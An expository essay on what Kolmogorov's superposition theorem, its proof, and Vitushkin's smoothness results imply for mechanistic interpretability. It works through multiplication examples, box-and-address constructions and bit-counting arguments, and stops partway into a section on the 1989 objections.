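# What existence theorems for decompositions imply for mechanistic interpretability

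## The question and the six steps of the inference

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain the internal computations of trained neural networks in terms of parts a person can understand. The best-known mathematical theorem about decomposing functions into parts is due to Andrey Kolmogorov, who proved in 1957 that every continuous function of many variables, each ranging over a fixed interval, can be written exactly as a combination of continuous one-variable functions and addition. A neural network computes a function of many variables, so the theorem seems relevant to interpretability. However, inferring from it that every network has simple parts, which researchers need only find, requires several further assumptions, some to be examined by mathematics and others by experiment.

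### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) set out the usual vocabulary in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Each sum is a *neuron*, its value for a particular input is its *activation*, and the activations of d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional *activation space*. A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Language models alternate MLP layers with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text.

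Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's error on examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers can inspect the weights, but a list of billions of numbers explains very little, so they look for larger units.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as one main form of this search. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test the hypotheses. Neurons often work poorly as the parts, though they are the obvious candidates, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures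 of both cats and cars. Much current work therefore starts from *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. A feature is often represented as a direction in activation space, and the position of the activations along that direction measures how strongly the property is present.

Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans find understandable, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third definition, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. If features must be understandable to humans, a network may compute with parts that are not features. Elhage and colleagues mention the possibility that AlphaFold, a system that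 predicts how proteins fold, relies on some chemical structure that people do not yet understand. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, tie features to human concepts and add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour connected with its concept.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe one that completes repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, a small two-layer model predicts C. One attention component writes information about each item into the position after it, so the position holding C carries a trace of the B before it. A second component, operating at the latest B, uses that trace to locate C. This explanation covers the parts, their connections and the resulting behaviour in a few sentences, and the field hopes to find roughly this kind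 of explanation on a larger scale.

### What an existence theorem establishes

A *decomposition* is a way of writing a function, or a network's computation, as a combination of simpler parts. An *existence theorem* is a proof that at least one object of a stated kind exists. For example, a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 must equal zero somewhere in between. We cannot learn from this theorem alone where the function crosses zero, or whether it does so more than once. Some existence proofs include a method for constructing the object, but the theorem holds whether or not anyone can carry out the method.

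Writers on neural networks cite the universal approximation theorem more often than any other existence theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, some network with a single layer between input and output approximates the function to within that margin. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the theorem gives neither the number of neurons required nor a way to find the weights, so an excellent set of weights may exist that training never reaches. Kolmogorov's theorem is stronger in that its representation is exact. However, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the representation as highly non-unique and notes that the one-variable functions applied to the inputs are not smooth in general.

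Both theorems concern functions, and a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. A network is a particular procedure for producing that pairing, and different procedures can produce the same one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents each word by a list of numbers. If we multiply every list by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that read those lists by the inverse matrix, the new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, although the individual numbers inside it are different. A theorem about the function therefore applies equally to both models.

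### Two meanings of "superposition"

Kolmogorov's result is often called the "superposition theorem", but "superposition" has an unrelated meaning in interpretability. In Kolmogorov's setting, superposing functions means composing them, feeding the output of one into another, as in sin(x²). In interpretability, the superposition hypothesis is the claim that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space. The term *feature superposition* refers only to this second sense.

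Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate feature superposition with colours. Suppose two neurons must record amounts of red, green and blue. Three arrows in the plane, 120 degrees apart, can stand for the three colours, and the sum of the arrows, each scaled by the amount of its colour, gives the point to store. Some different colours then land on the same point. For example, a dark red with one third of the full amount of red and no green or blue shares a point with a salmon that has full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out. If no colour mixes more than two of the three primaries, each point stands for exactly one colour, but this restriction excludes salmon and white. Allowing only a few features to be active at once is called *sparsity*, and the case for feature superposition depends heavily on it. Barez and colleagues stress that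 superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can also respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

### The six premises

Spelled out in full, the argument from a theorem about functions to meaningful components of a network needs six premises.

1. Existence: the function that the network computes has a decomposition into parts of a simple kind.
2. Regularity: the parts are well behaved enough for someone to describe them.
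3. Size: there are few enough parts for someone to study.
4. Realisation: the trained network actually computes its output by means of these parts.
5. Uniqueness: no rival decomposition fits equally well.
6. Meaning: a person can understand the parts and how they combine.

A mathematician could settle Existence, Regularity and Size for a given function without looking inside a network. Realisation is a claim about one trained network, so the evidence for it has to come from that network. Meaning depends on both the parts and the people interpreting them.

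How much Uniqueness matters is debatable. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. By that standard, two rival decompositions might both be good enough if both support correct predictions. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim, because one decomposition might contain a part that looks like the aim while its rival does not. In either case, Elhage and colleagues add that it is not enough for a network to be decomposable, because researchers also need a way to find the decomposition.

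### Multiplication as a worked example

The product of two numbers is a function of two variables, and it comes apart into one-variable functions and addition in more than one way. Halverson gives two:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

xy = exp(log x + log y), for positive x and y

For x = 3 and y = 5, the squares of the sum and difference give (64 − 4)/4 = 15. The logarithms of 3 and 5 add up to the logarithm of 15, and the exponential function turns that back into 15. Both identities are exact, so Existence holds for each.

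The two already differ on Regularity. Squaring is smooth, meaning its slope is bounded if its inputs are. The slope of the logarithm at x is 1/x, which is 1,000 at x = 0.001 and grows without limit as x approaches zero. The logarithm has no value at zero, so Halverson offers the squares for anyone who wants the whole range from 0 to 1, including the endpoints.

How the two recipes compare in size depends on the task. For a single product, both are tiny. The squares recipe needs two sums and two squarings, and the logarithm recipe needs one sum, two logarithms and an exponential. For a product of ten positive numbers, the logarithm recipe is smaller. It needs ten logarithms, one sum and one exponential, while the squares identity has to be applied nine times, which takes eighteen squarings.

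The algebra cannot establish realisation, because neither identity shows how a given network multiplies. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a small experiment in *KAN*. Their Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, carry learned one-variable functions on their connections and only add at their nodes. When they built a multiplying network by hand, they used the difference of squares above. When they trained one on examples and pruned the parts it did not need, the remaining functions were linear and quadratic, and the network computed 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). This third identity uses neither logarithms nor the difference x − y. For division of positive numbers, the trained network did learn to use logarithms.

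Unlike an ordinary network, a KAN shows its one-variable functions explicitly. A ReLU network contains no squaring units. Its output is piecewise linear, so it can approximate xy over a bounded range but never equal it exactly. Kolmogorov's theorem still applies to this output because it is continuous, but the theorem does not require the one-variable functions in the decomposition to be squares or logarithms.

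Evidence for Realisation has to come from inside the network. One common method is activation patching, which Barez and colleagues describe as replacing an internal value with another and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a network multiplies x = 3 and y = 5 using a difference of squares. A researcher who overwrites x − y with zero and leaves x + y alone should see the output change from 15 to 16. A network that multiplies using logarithms has no x − y to overwrite. Both networks give the same output for every pair of positive numbers, so the researcher needs an intervention to tell them apart.

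Multiplication has no unique decomposition. For every nonzero number c, xy also equals ((x + cy)² − (x − cy)²)/(4c), so there are infinitely many decompositions that use squares alone. We can choose one by adding a criterion, but the choice depends on the criterion. For example, requiring the decomposition to work for negative numbers rules out logarithms, but preferring few parts when multiplying many numbers favours them.

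Whether the parts have Meaning depends on what x and y stand for. If they are the sides of a rectangle, x + y is half its perimeter, and the squares identity can be drawn as four copies of the rectangle around a small square of side x − y, together making a large square of side x + y. If x is a price and y is the number of items sold, x + y adds dollars to items and means nothing, though the formula still gives the right revenue. Parts can also make sense only after long study. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that learned to do addition on a clock face using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. Researchers understood that strategy only in retrospect.

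### Who has relied on the theorems, and who has objected

Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich (1993) sum up the usual attitude to Kolmogorov's theorem between 1957 and 1987 as "interesting math, but of no use". Then Robert Hecht-Nielsen, in *Kolmogorov's mapping neural network existence theorem* (1987), proposed that the theorem's formula describes a neural network and could help people understand such networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) declared the theorem irrelevant in *Representation Properties of Networks*, and Kurkova (1991) answered them in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*. Their dispute was largely about Regularity. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (2020) instead considers whether the theorem explains why additional layers help a network.

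Liu and colleagues applied the theorem to interpretability. They acknowledged that it had been judged "theoretically sound but practically useless" and that its one-variable functions can be too irregular to learn. They were still optimistic because they allowed networks with more layers and nodes than Kolmogorov's formula has, and because they expected most functions in science and daily life to be smooth and to have a sparse compositional structure, meaning that they can be built from a few parts that each depend on few variables. For Regularity and Size, they therefore rely on an assumption about the world that does not follow from the theorem. They also wrote that, in a sense, "the only true multivariate function is addition", which Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, lists as a common misreading of the theorem.

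Research on feature superposition draws on other mathematics. Elhage and colleagues note that a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but that the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. They also cite compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. They treat these results only as reasons to find the superposition hypothesis plausible. They believe in features mainly because of observations, such as neurons in image models that detect curves.

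The mathematician Michael Freedman takes a position between the two camps on Kolmogorov's theorem. In *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate Neural Network Learning* (2024), he calls the theorem's relevance to machine learning "much debated" and agrees with the critics that the one-variable functions must be wild and appear impossible to train. But he thinks the debate has wrongly focused on the theorem's statement, and that the proof is more useful for understanding how networks learn.

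## Kolmogorov's theorem and how its proof builds the parts

Freedman's suggestion to study the proof is practical, because the main idea is to cut a square into boxes and number them. The proof also shows what the one-variable functions do. They have little in common with the squares and logarithms used to multiply two numbers.

### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

The quadratic formula gives the solutions of an equation in terms of its coefficients, using arithmetic and a square root, which is a function of one variable. Similar formulas exist for equations of degree three and four, and Niels Henrik Abel showed that they run out after that. In 1900 David Hilbert asked about a much broader class of formulas, built from any continuous functions at all. He chose the equation

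x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0

because mathematicians already knew how to reduce every seventh-degree equation to this form. Its solution x depends on the three numbers a, b and c. Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, recounts that Hilbert wanted a proof that no combination of continuous functions of two variables could produce this solution. It was the thirteenth of his 23 famous problems, and he stayed attached to it. When he reviewed progress on the whole list in 1927, he gave five pages to the thirteenth problem and three to the other 22.

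In 1956 Kolmogorov showed that every continuous function of any number of variables can be built from continuous functions of three variables. In 1957 his student Vladimir Arnold showed that functions of two variables are enough, which refuted Hilbert's conjecture after more than fifty years. Soon afterwards, in *On the representation of continuous functions of many variables by superposition*, Kolmogorov (1957) showed that functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough. These results hold for continuous functions. The answer changes if the functions must also be smooth, and the critics of 1989 based their case on that difference.

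### The statement

Let f be a continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1. Then

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where q runs from 0 to 2n and p runs from 1 to n. The φ_qp are the *inner functions*, which act on one input each. The g_q are the *outer functions*, which act on the sums. All of them are continuous functions of one variable.

For n = 2, the formula has five sums of two inner functions each, so it contains ten inner functions and five outer ones. In general it contains (2n + 1)(n + 1) functions, which for ten variables means 210 inner functions and 21 outer ones.

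We choose the inner functions before we know the function f, using only the number of variables. We then fit only the outer functions to f. The same ten inner functions therefore work for every continuous function of two variables.

Later mathematicians shortened the formula. George Lorentz was the first to notice that the outer functions can all be the same, according to *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025). For two variables, the version that Morris proves is

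f(x, y) = g(φ₁(x) + λφ₁(y)) + … + g(φ₅(x) + λφ₅(y)),

with five inner functions, one constant λ and a single outer function g. David Sprecher went further and replaced the inner functions with shifted copies of one function. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) combines the two reductions into a formula with one inner function and one outer function.

Replacing the outer functions with a single function g simplifies the representation less than it seems to. Ismayilova and Ismailov (2023), in *On the Kolmogorov neural networks*, obtain g by adding a different constant to each sum, so that the sums fall in separate intervals. On each interval, g reproduces one of the old outer functions, so it is as complicated as all of them together.

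### Boxes, gaps and addresses

The proof for two variables contains every idea needed for the general case. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten strips of width 0.1. Following Morris, we make five copies of the interval and remove two strips from each. Copy 1 loses the strips that start at 0 and 0.5, copy 2 loses those at 0.1 and 0.6, and so on up to copy 5, which loses those at 0.4 and 0.9. We call the removed strips *gaps* and the remaining pieces, which are at most 0.4 wide, *blocks*.

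Using the blocks of one copy on both axes cuts the square into boxes with gaps between them. In *A Guided Proof of the Kolmogorov Arnold Representation Theorem*, Gilmore compares these gaps to roads that meet at intersections. Every strip is a gap in exactly one copy, so x falls in a gap in at most one of the five copies, and so does y. Each point of the square is therefore inside a box in at least three copies.

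The inner functions are shaped like staircases. In copy k, the function φ_k is constant on each block and rises to its next value in the gap before the next block. The gaps are necessary because a continuous function cannot jump between values.

The flat values need to be arranged so that the sum of the x value and the y value identifies the box. For the small grid here, ordinary decimal digits are enough. Number the columns and rows of each copy from 0, and give each box the address

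100 × copy + 10 × row + column.

The column depends only on x and the row only on y, so the address is a sum of one-variable functions, as the theorem requires. Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations*, numbers boxes in much the same way, in a base as large as the number of blocks. Morris gives the blocks rational values and multiplies those for y by an irrational λ. Different pairs of rational numbers (a, b) never give the same a + λb, so the same λ works however fine the grid is.

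At the address of each box, the outer function g equals one third of the value of f at the centre of the box. Straight lines connect the values of g at neighbouring addresses. We divide by three because at least three copies will give a usable value.

For f(x, y) = xy, the example from the previous section, the correct value at x = 0.75, y = 0.45 is 0.3375.

| Copy | Position of x = 0.75 | Position of y = 0.45 | Address | Value of g |
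|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | column 1 (0.6 to 1) | row 0 (0.1 to 0.5) | 101 | 0.080 |
| 2 | column 2 (0.7 to 1) | row 1 (0.2 to 0.6) | 212 | 0.113 |
| 3 | gap between columns 1 and 2 | row 1 (0.3 to 0.7) | 311.5 | 0.117 |
| 4 | column 1 (0.4 to 0.8) | row 1 (0.4 to 0.8) | 411 | 0.120 |
| 5 | column 1 (0.5 to 0.9) | gap between rows 0 and 1 | 506 | 0.047 |

For copy 1, the centre of the box is (0.8, 0.3), where the product is 0.24, and a third of that is 0.080. Copies 1, 2 and 4 together contribute 0.313, which is close to the correct value, and finer boxes would bring it closer. Copies 3 and 5 wrongly add 0.163, so the total is 0.477, which is 0.139 too large.

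Copy 5 shows where the unwanted part comes from. The number 506 is not the address of any box. It falls between 501 (lower right) and 510 (upper left). These addresses are neighbours on the number line, but their boxes are at opposite corners of the square, so the value of g between them has no particular connection with the point we asked about.

### Driving the error to zero

Let M be the largest absolute value of f. If the boxes are small enough that f hardly varies within any of them, three good copies reproduce f almost exactly. The other two contribute at most M/3 each. The remaining error is therefore at most about 2M/3 anywhere in the square. (If a point happens to lie in a box in four copies, we count three of them as good and treat the fourth as part of the error, so the bound still holds.)

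The error is itself a continuous function, so the proof can repeat the construction on it with finer boxes. Its largest value is at most about two thirds of M, and a second outer function reduces that to about four ninths of M. After k rounds the error is at most about (2/3)ᵏ of M, which is 1.7% after ten rounds.

The corrections to g shrink at the same rate, so their sum converges to a continuous function. This function is the theorem's g, and it makes the formula exact.

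Published versions of the proof differ in how much they store in each round. Bar-Natan (2002), in *Kolmogorov's Solution of Hilbert's 13th Problem*, multiplies the error by 2/3 plus an arbitrarily small margin in each round. Gilmore lets f vary by up to M/6 within a box and gets a factor of 5/6, which takes 22 rounds to bring the error below 2%. Morris stores only the sign of f, not its size. After scaling f so that M = 1, he sets g to 1/7 at the address of a box where f is positive throughout, and to −1/7 where f is negative throughout. This still reduces the error to less than 8/9 of its previous value in each round, and 34 rounds bring it below 2%.

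Each round needs finer boxes, but the inner functions have to stay the same throughout. Kolmogorov solved this by building all the levels of detail into the staircase in advance. Kurkova describes this as replacing each step with a flight of smaller steps, then replacing those steps in the same way, without end.

In Gilmore's version, each change is at most half as large as the one before, so the staircases converge to a continuous limit with no flat parts. Each box now maps to a short interval of the number line instead of a single address, but the intervals of different boxes at the same level never overlap, so g can still take a separate value on each.

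Morris follows a different route, due to Jean-Pierre Kahane and Torbjörn Hedberg. For any one function f, we can make arbitrarily small changes to any five continuous functions so that they work as inner functions for one round. Morris then takes an infinite list of functions that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function, and uses the Baire category theorem to show that almost all choices of five, in a precise sense, work for the whole list. This argument does not construct any of them, but Jürgen Braun and Michael Griebel have given a constructive proof of Kolmogorov's theorem.

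### Why there are 2n + 1 copies

In the worst case, each of a point's n coordinates falls in a gap of a different copy, so at most n of the m copies are bad and at least m − n are good. Each good copy has to supply f/(m − n), so the bad ones can together add an error of up to n/(m − n) times M. The error shrinks only if this ratio is below 1, so the good copies must outnumber the bad. The smallest m that achieves this is 2n + 1.

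For two variables, and boxes small enough to ignore the variation of f inside them, the numbers are as follows.

| Copies | Good, at least | Bad, at most | Error ratio per round | Rounds to get below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | never |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 1/5 | 3 |

Dzhenzher points out that with four copies the bound is no better than the one from setting g to zero everywhere. More copies speed up the convergence. But if the gaps keep the same width γ, the blocks between them have width γ(m − 1), so adding copies makes the boxes larger and f varies more within each one. Narrower gaps compensate for this but require more boxes.

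The error shrinks more slowly when there are more variables. With ten variables and the minimum of 21 copies, each round reduces the error to 10/11 of its previous size, so it takes 42 rounds to fall below 2% of where it started.

This argument shows only that the method of boxes needs 2n + 1 copies. Morris cites work by Yaki Sternfeld, Michael Levin and Yasunao Hattori implying that no method can represent every continuous function with fewer sums.

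### An address code and a table

In the worked example, the inner functions identify which box the point is in, and the outer function returns a product that someone calculated beforehand, so no step multiplies x by y. The squares identity from the previous section is a method of multiplication, whereas this decomposition is more like looking up the answer in a printed multiplication table.

Suppose we replace xy with the brightness of a photograph at the point (x, y), smoothed enough to be continuous. The inner functions do not change. Address 411 still means that x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.8, and only the number stored there is different. The inner functions carry no information about the task because we fixed them before choosing it, so a researcher who examined them in complete detail could not tell whether they were being used to represent xy or the photograph.

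Kolmogorov's theorem covers continuous functions, but Ismayilova and Ismailov proved that the same inner functions also represent every discontinuous function and every unbounded one, provided that g may be discontinuous or unbounded too. In their network version of the formula, only g depends on f.

*The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* contains a simpler construction that makes the coding explicit. It interleaves the decimal digits of x and y, so that 0.75 and 0.45 become 0.7455. This number is the sum of a function of x, which contributes 0.7050, and a function of y, which contributes 0.0405. Since we can recover both inputs from the combined number, a single outer function can assign it the value of f at that point. This gives an exact decomposition of any function at all, with one sum instead of five, and the proof takes a few lines. However, the inner function jumps,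 for example where 0.4999… turns into 0.5. Most of Kolmogorov's proof is devoted to avoiding such jumps. The copies and gaps serve that purpose and do not make the code any more informative about f.

The particular code hardly matters either. *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions* (Dzhenzher, 2026) considers an adversary who distorts the hidden-layer values, which the inner functions produce, using any map from a countable list of continuous and reversible ones. If the inner functions are chosen to suit the list, g can be readjusted to recover f exactly after any of these distortions. Dzhenzher presents this as a form of robustness for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, but it is discouraging for interpretability because nothing in f favours one set of hidden values over another.

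The outer function does contain all the information about f, but in an awkward order, because neighbouring entries can describe distant parts of the square, as addresses 501 and 510 showed. To interpret an entry, we have to decode its address, and then we learn roughly what f equals in one box. We could learn the same by running the network on an input from that box.

So the theorem establishes the Existence premise but does little to support Meaning. It applies to a continuous surface drawn through a thousand random heights as well as it does to multiplication, even though there is no rule behind the heights to discover. Because the theorem covers both cases, it cannot be evidence that a particular network is more like multiplication than like the random surface.

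### Could a universal code still be useful?

One might reply that a code can be useful without containing any information about the task. A library's shelf marks are the same for every reader but still make books easier to find. Freedman defends the inner functions similarly, saying that the inner map "does not try to learn anything" but makes it possible to find g. He wonders whether trained networks divide their work in a similar way, and points to observations that training often changes the early layers of a randomly initialised network only slightly.

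Some evidence from practice supports this. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* draws a comparison with pre-training, in which engineers take a network trained on one classification problem and retrain only its last layer for another. Since this works, the early layers must compute something fairly general. Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, look for the local pattern of Kolmogorov's inner map in ordinary networks after training.

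The reply is right that the proof needs the inner functions, which turn a problem in many variables into a problem in one. But a function can be useful to the next layer without being meaningful to a person, and the inner functions are general in a different sense from early layers that detect curves. Those layers are useful for many of the image tasks people care about because photographs of many different things contain curves, so their generality reflects something about the data. Kolmogorov's inner functions work for every continuous function, including the random surface, so they cannot depend on any regularity in the data or the task.

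If early layers were a universal code in Kolmogorov's sense, they would not need to adapt to a new task, since a new outer function would always be enough. *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* reports that on real datasets the first layers still depend somewhat on the problem, and that updating all the weights on the new data works better than retraining only the last layer. This suggests that early layers contain something specific to their data, as interpretability researchers hope, whereas Kolmogorov's inner functions by design do not. It doesn't rule out a partly universal code, because a fixed code could be sufficient in principle and still be hard for training to use.

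## Smooth parts and wild parts

Kolmogorov's proof produces inner functions shaped like staircases with steps at every scale, and outer functions that list the values of f in an awkward order. The Regularity premise requires parts that someone could describe, so it matters whether smoother functions could replace these. A theorem from 1954, three years before Kolmogorov's, shows that for some f they cannot.

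### Vitushkin's theorem

Anatoliy Vitushkin, a doctoral student of Kolmogorov, compared functions by two numbers: how many variables they have and how many derivatives. Feng and Gartside (2009), in *On Hilbert's 13th Problem*, state his result as follows. Suppose that

n/s > k/r.

Then some functions of n variables with continuous derivatives of order s are not compositions of functions of k variables with continuous derivatives of order r.

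The ratio n/s rises with the number of variables and falls with smoothness. If f and its parts are equally smooth, s equals r, and the inequality holds whenever the parts have fewer variables than f. For example, some continuously differentiable functions of three variables cannot be composed from continuously differentiable functions of two. Some continuously differentiable functions of two variables also cannot be composed from addition and continuously differentiable functions of one variable.

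Hilbert expected something like this when he posed his thirteenth problem. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, conclude that his intuition was sound but that he measured complexity wrongly. The number of variables relative to smoothness is a better measure than the number of variables alone, which Kolmogorov's theorem shows to be a poor one.

### Counting bits

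Kolmogorov later found another proof of Vitushkin's theorem. Ablayev and Ablayeva (2010), in *A Communication Approach to the Superposition Problem*, describe the proof as a comparison of entropies. The entropy of a class of functions is the number of bits needed to specify any member of the class to within an error e.

To describe a function of two variables on the unit square with slopes of at most 1, we can cut the square into cells of side e. The function changes by only about e inside a cell, so one rounded value per cell describes it well enough. Values in neighbouring cells are close, so each takes only a few bits to record.

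No description can do much better, because a function in the class can have a small bump of height about e on every cell, with each bump pointing up or down independently. Any two different choices of directions give functions that differ noticeably in at least one cell, so the description needs at least one bit per cell. With e = 0.01 there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 cells, compared with only 100 for a function of one variable with the same bound on its slope.

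Bounding more derivatives makes the cells larger. If the derivatives of order s are bounded, a bump of width w can reach a height of only about w^s. Bumps of height e therefore need cells of side e^(1/s), and a cube of n dimensions holds about e^(−n/s) of them. The n/s in this exponent is Vitushkin's ratio.

Suppose we could compose every function in the two-variable class from N one-variable functions with bounded slopes. We could then specify f by specifying the parts and how they fit together. Addition is always the same function, so it takes no bits to specify. Small errors in the parts grow as they pass through later parts, but the slope bounds limit this growth to a constant factor. Ignoring constants, the parts therefore supply about N/e bits, while f can require 1/e².

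| Error e | Bits for f | Bits per part | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Steeper parts or more layers change the constants, but any fixed number of parts eventually provides too few bits. So for each way of fitting parts together and each bound on their slopes, there are functions the parts cannot represent. We can list all these combinations by using whole numbers for the bounds, and the Baire category theorem then gives a single function that none of them can represent.

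The counting argument does not rule out a decomposition when f is smooth enough. If f has two variables and two derivatives, specifying it to within error e takes only about 1/e bits. A few one-variable parts with one derivative could supply that many bits, but this does not prove that such parts exist.

A counting argument also produces no example of a function that resists decomposition. Marchenkov (2013), in *Interpolation and Superpositions of Multivariate Continuous Functions*, gives a different proof of Vitushkin's results, based on interpolation. Ablayev and Ablayeva construct an explicit example for a related class of less regular functions. They cover parts of the cube with small bumps and set the direction of each bump by a pointer rule. Some binary digits of the cell's position determine which other digit to read, and the bump points up if that digit is 1 and down if it is 0. No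 two-level formula of the kind they consider can express this function if the formula's first-level functions are equally regular and have fewer variables. The rule takes only a few sentences to explain, so a person can understand a function that has no decomposition of the required kind.

### How merely continuous parts escape the count

The count relies on limits to how much each part can store and how much later parts can magnify an error, and neither limit holds for functions that are only continuous.

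A continuous function can be a zigzag with a million teeth, and it can store a million bits through the choice of which teeth to leave out. Five such functions can easily store the 10,000 bits of f. There is also no general limit on how much an outer function can magnify errors in the inner functions. If an outer function rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of one millionth, an error of one millionth in an inner function can ruin the result.

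Kolmogorov's formula uses this freedom. Since the inner functions do not depend on f, the outer functions must encode all the information that distinguishes one f from another. This limits how smooth the outer functions can be, whichever inner functions we choose.

Mathematicians quantify this with a weaker condition than a bounded slope. A function g is Hölder continuous with exponent α if |g(t) − g(u)| ≤ C|t − u|^α for some constant C. When α = 1, the condition bounds the slope, and g is called Lipschitz. Smaller exponents allow sharper changes. A one-variable function with exponent α can store about e^(−1/α) bits, so storing e^(−2) bits requires an exponent of at most 1/2. If f ranges over all functions of two variables with slopes of at most 1, some of the outer functions must be at least this rough. With exponent 1/2, moving the input by one millionth can change the output by about one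 thousandth.

### How smooth can the inner functions be?

The inner functions don't have to be as wild. In Sprecher's version of the theorem, which Ismayilova and Ismailov use, the inner function has exponent ln 2/ln γ, where γ is a whole number of at least 2n + 2 and n is the number of variables. The largest possible exponent is therefore about 0.39 for two variables and about 0.22 for ten.

Fridman (1967), in *An improvement in the smoothness of the functions*, showed that the inner functions can be Lipschitz, with slopes that never exceed 1. Actor and Knepley (2017), in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*, report that no one had given a method for computing such functions in the fifty years since. Their algorithm repeatedly cuts gaps into intervals that are still too long. Before each cut, it fills holes in the other copies wherever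 the cut would leave a point without enough boxes. At level j the slopes stay below 1 − 2^(−j), so they do not exceed 1 in the limit.

A Lipschitz function can still have infinitely many corners, and the inner functions must have them. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes the Lipschitz condition as the best possible, because of a theorem by Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin that Actor and Knepley quote. The theorem covers any finite set of continuously differentiable inner functions, even ones that depend on all the variables at once. Some polynomial cannot be written as a sum of outer functions applied to these inner functions, however wild the outer functions are. Such sums also stay a positive distance away from most continuous functions, so they cannot approximate those functions to arbitrary accuracy.

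This result does not come from counting bits, because the outer functions may store as many as we like. It depends on which points the inner functions fail to distinguish. Suppose the inner functions are simply x and y, so that f(x, y) = g₁(x) + g₂(y). Then

f(0, 0) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(1, 1) = 0

for every choice of g₁ and g₂. For f = xy the left side is 1, so no outer functions can work. The inner functions x + y and x − y do work for xy, as the squares identity from the first section shows. But the same test, turned by 45 degrees, rules them out for x² − y². More linear inner functions require larger patterns of points, and some polynomial always fails the test. A smooth curved function looks straight under enough magnification, which suggests why curving the inner functions does not help, although the proof is harder.

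Actor and Knepley describe a tempting mistake of this kind. They start with staircases that separate all the boxes at every level, as the proof requires, and refine them until they converge to straight lines. For two variables, all five sums then become x + √2·y plus a constant. Each sum has the same value at (0, 0.354) and (0.5, 0), and at every point on the line between them. The formula can therefore represent only functions that are constant along lines parallel to this one.

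Even a very smooth f may not decompose into smooth parts. The count does not cover analytic functions, which have derivatives of every order and equal a power series near each point. But *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables* (Vitushkin, 1964) showed that some analytic functions cannot be represented as linear superpositions of continuously differentiable functions of fewer variables. Linear superpositions are sums like the ones in the Vitushkin–Henkin theorem.

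### Moving the roughness around

Fridman's improvement makes the inner functions less steep but the outer functions steeper. In the previous section's example, the address was 100 × copy + 10 × row + column. The inner functions rose by up to 10 across a gap of width 0.1, a slope of 100, while g changed by less than 1/3 between neighbouring addresses. If we divide all the addresses by 100, no inner function is steeper than 1, but g becomes 100 times steeper.

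Finer grids can force g to be steeper. With slopes of at most 1, the sum of two inner functions varies over a range of at most 2. A grid of 100 × 100 boxes needs 10,000 separate intervals in that range, so on average they are at most 0.0002 apart. Neighbouring intervals can belong to distant boxes, so g may have to change by as much as 1/3 between them, a slope of about 1,700. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 boxes multiplies this slope by 100. Stretching the inner functions would make g less steep, but the exact theorem needs infinitely fine boxes, and no finite stretch is enough for those.

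### The objections of 1989

Hecht-Nielsen had presented Kolmogorov's formula as a neural network. Poggio and Girosi rejected this use of it in the short paper that called the theorem irrelevant. They argued against it at greater length in their memo, where a section heading describes exact representation as "hopeless".

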